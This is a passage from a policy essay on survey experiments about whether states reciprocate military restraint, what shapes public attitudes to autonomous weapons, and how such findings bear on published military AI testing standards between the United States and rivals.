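The size of the Russian withdrawal mattered most when the United States began as the weaker side, because a large withdrawal reversed the balance. When one closure would have left Russia ahead, even people who thought its leader was sincere were reluctant to reciprocate. None of the four cases produced a majority in favor of reciprocating. If other countries' citizens react the same way, a state that leads in military AI will have trouble persuading weaker rivals to hold back.

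The Russian leader's reputation mattered too. When the United States was stronger, support for answering a small gesture was 16 percentage points higher if the leader was known for preferring diplomacy to force. A larger gesture did not significantly narrow that gap. This could be a problem for the Pentagon's safety rules, since foreigners may judge them by its secretary's declaration that "speed wins".

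People also differ in how readily they accept reassurance from anyone. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two survey experiments with the American public about the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. Those who needed the least reassurance changed their minds the most, so the same costly signal pushed opinion further apart.

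This complicates the earlier example, in which a rival finishes its tests once it sees at least a two-thirds chance that the leader is being careful. Officials in a real government have different estimates. An American standard might raise one Chinese official's estimate from 60 to 70 percent and leave a more suspicious general's at 30. If the general decides, China still won't finish its tests, even though its officials are more trusting on average.

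Governments also make such judgments in groups. In a large experiment that Kertzer describes, groups started with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did and changed them less when they received new information. The experiment tested judgments about willingness to fight, not willingness to show restraint. But if groups are as slow to revise their judgments about restraint, surveys of individuals will overstate how much a published standard can change a government's mind.

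Research of this kind is rarer in China. Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek ran parallel survey experiments there and in the United States, and found that both publics reasoned as the security dilemma predicts. Asking people to consider the other country's point of view did not reliably calm them, and could backfire when they felt threatened. This gives American officials reason to doubt that Chinese readers will see a testing rule as Americans do.

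### Attitudes to autonomous weapons

Survey experiments on autonomous weapons have mostly tested what makes people accept them. *How not to measure the public conscience* (Carpenter, 2016) describes a 2013 survey which found that a majority of Americans, including a majority of military personnel, opposed such weapons. Respondents who were unsure tended to favour precaution.

*Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (Horowitz, 2016) built on that survey by adding context to its question. Americans became significantly more willing to develop autonomous weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were developing them. In a talk reported in The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Horowitz said that people's moral qualms went away once they heard that adversaries were already deploying the technology.

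Carpenter objected to using these results as evidence that the public was less opposed than it had seemed. Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, defended the design but called the earlier survey "path-breaking". Carpenter has a point if the question is about conscience, because people who have just read about a threat are partly reporting their fear, but researchers studying arms races need to measure that fear.

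The experiment therefore supports half of the race-to-the-bottom argument, that a rival's progress weakens support for restraint. It did not test the other half, that a rival's restraint strengthens that support, and this can't be inferred from the first result because people may react more strongly to threats than to reassurance. The experiment also included no questions about safety. Someone who wants to match a rival's autonomous weapons may still want engineers to test them properly.

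Later studies have not filled the gap. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, published in 2023, examined how far attitudes shift with worries about accidents, responsibility and the indignity of being killed by a machine, none of which concerns a rival's behaviour. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including China and Russia, but it measured how much people rely on an AI system's advice when they identify aircraft. *Human vs. Machine*, a 2024 paper, reported a war game in which 214 national security experts handled a fictional crisis between the United States and China. It compared the experts' decisions with those of language models, and did not vary whether either country had published a safety standard.

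### From students and voters to governments

Voters may be a better substitute for officials than they seem. In earlier experiments, political elites and the public usually reacted similarly to the same scenario. The Arctic survey's conclusions also held among the respondents who most resembled elites in age, income, education and political interest. But no survey reproduces a real defence minister's secret intelligence, disagreeing advisers and need to protect a weapons programme's budget.

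Visibility limits these findings more than the choice of participants does. In almost all this research, the responding side could see the other's restraint, or the researcher told it what had happened. Players saw points, respondents read that bases had closed, and armies could learn how an enemy treated its prisoners. A government deciding whether to match an American testing standard would have to take most of the testing on trust. The rates of reciprocity in these studies are therefore probably higher than such a standard would achieve.

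One difference could make armies more likely to reciprocate than the people in the experiments were. Testing a drone can benefit an army whatever its rival does, but none of the experiments asked people to reciprocate something that was also good for them.

A direct test would not be hard to design. Researchers could give procurement officers a scenario in which a promising drone needs eight more months of trials, and ask whether they would field it early. One group would read that the rival had published a testing standard, a second would read that inspectors had confirmed the rival was following one, and a third would read nothing about standards. Comparing the first two groups would show how much of the effect depends on verification. Recruiting Chinese and Russian officers who were free to answer would be much harder than designing the test.
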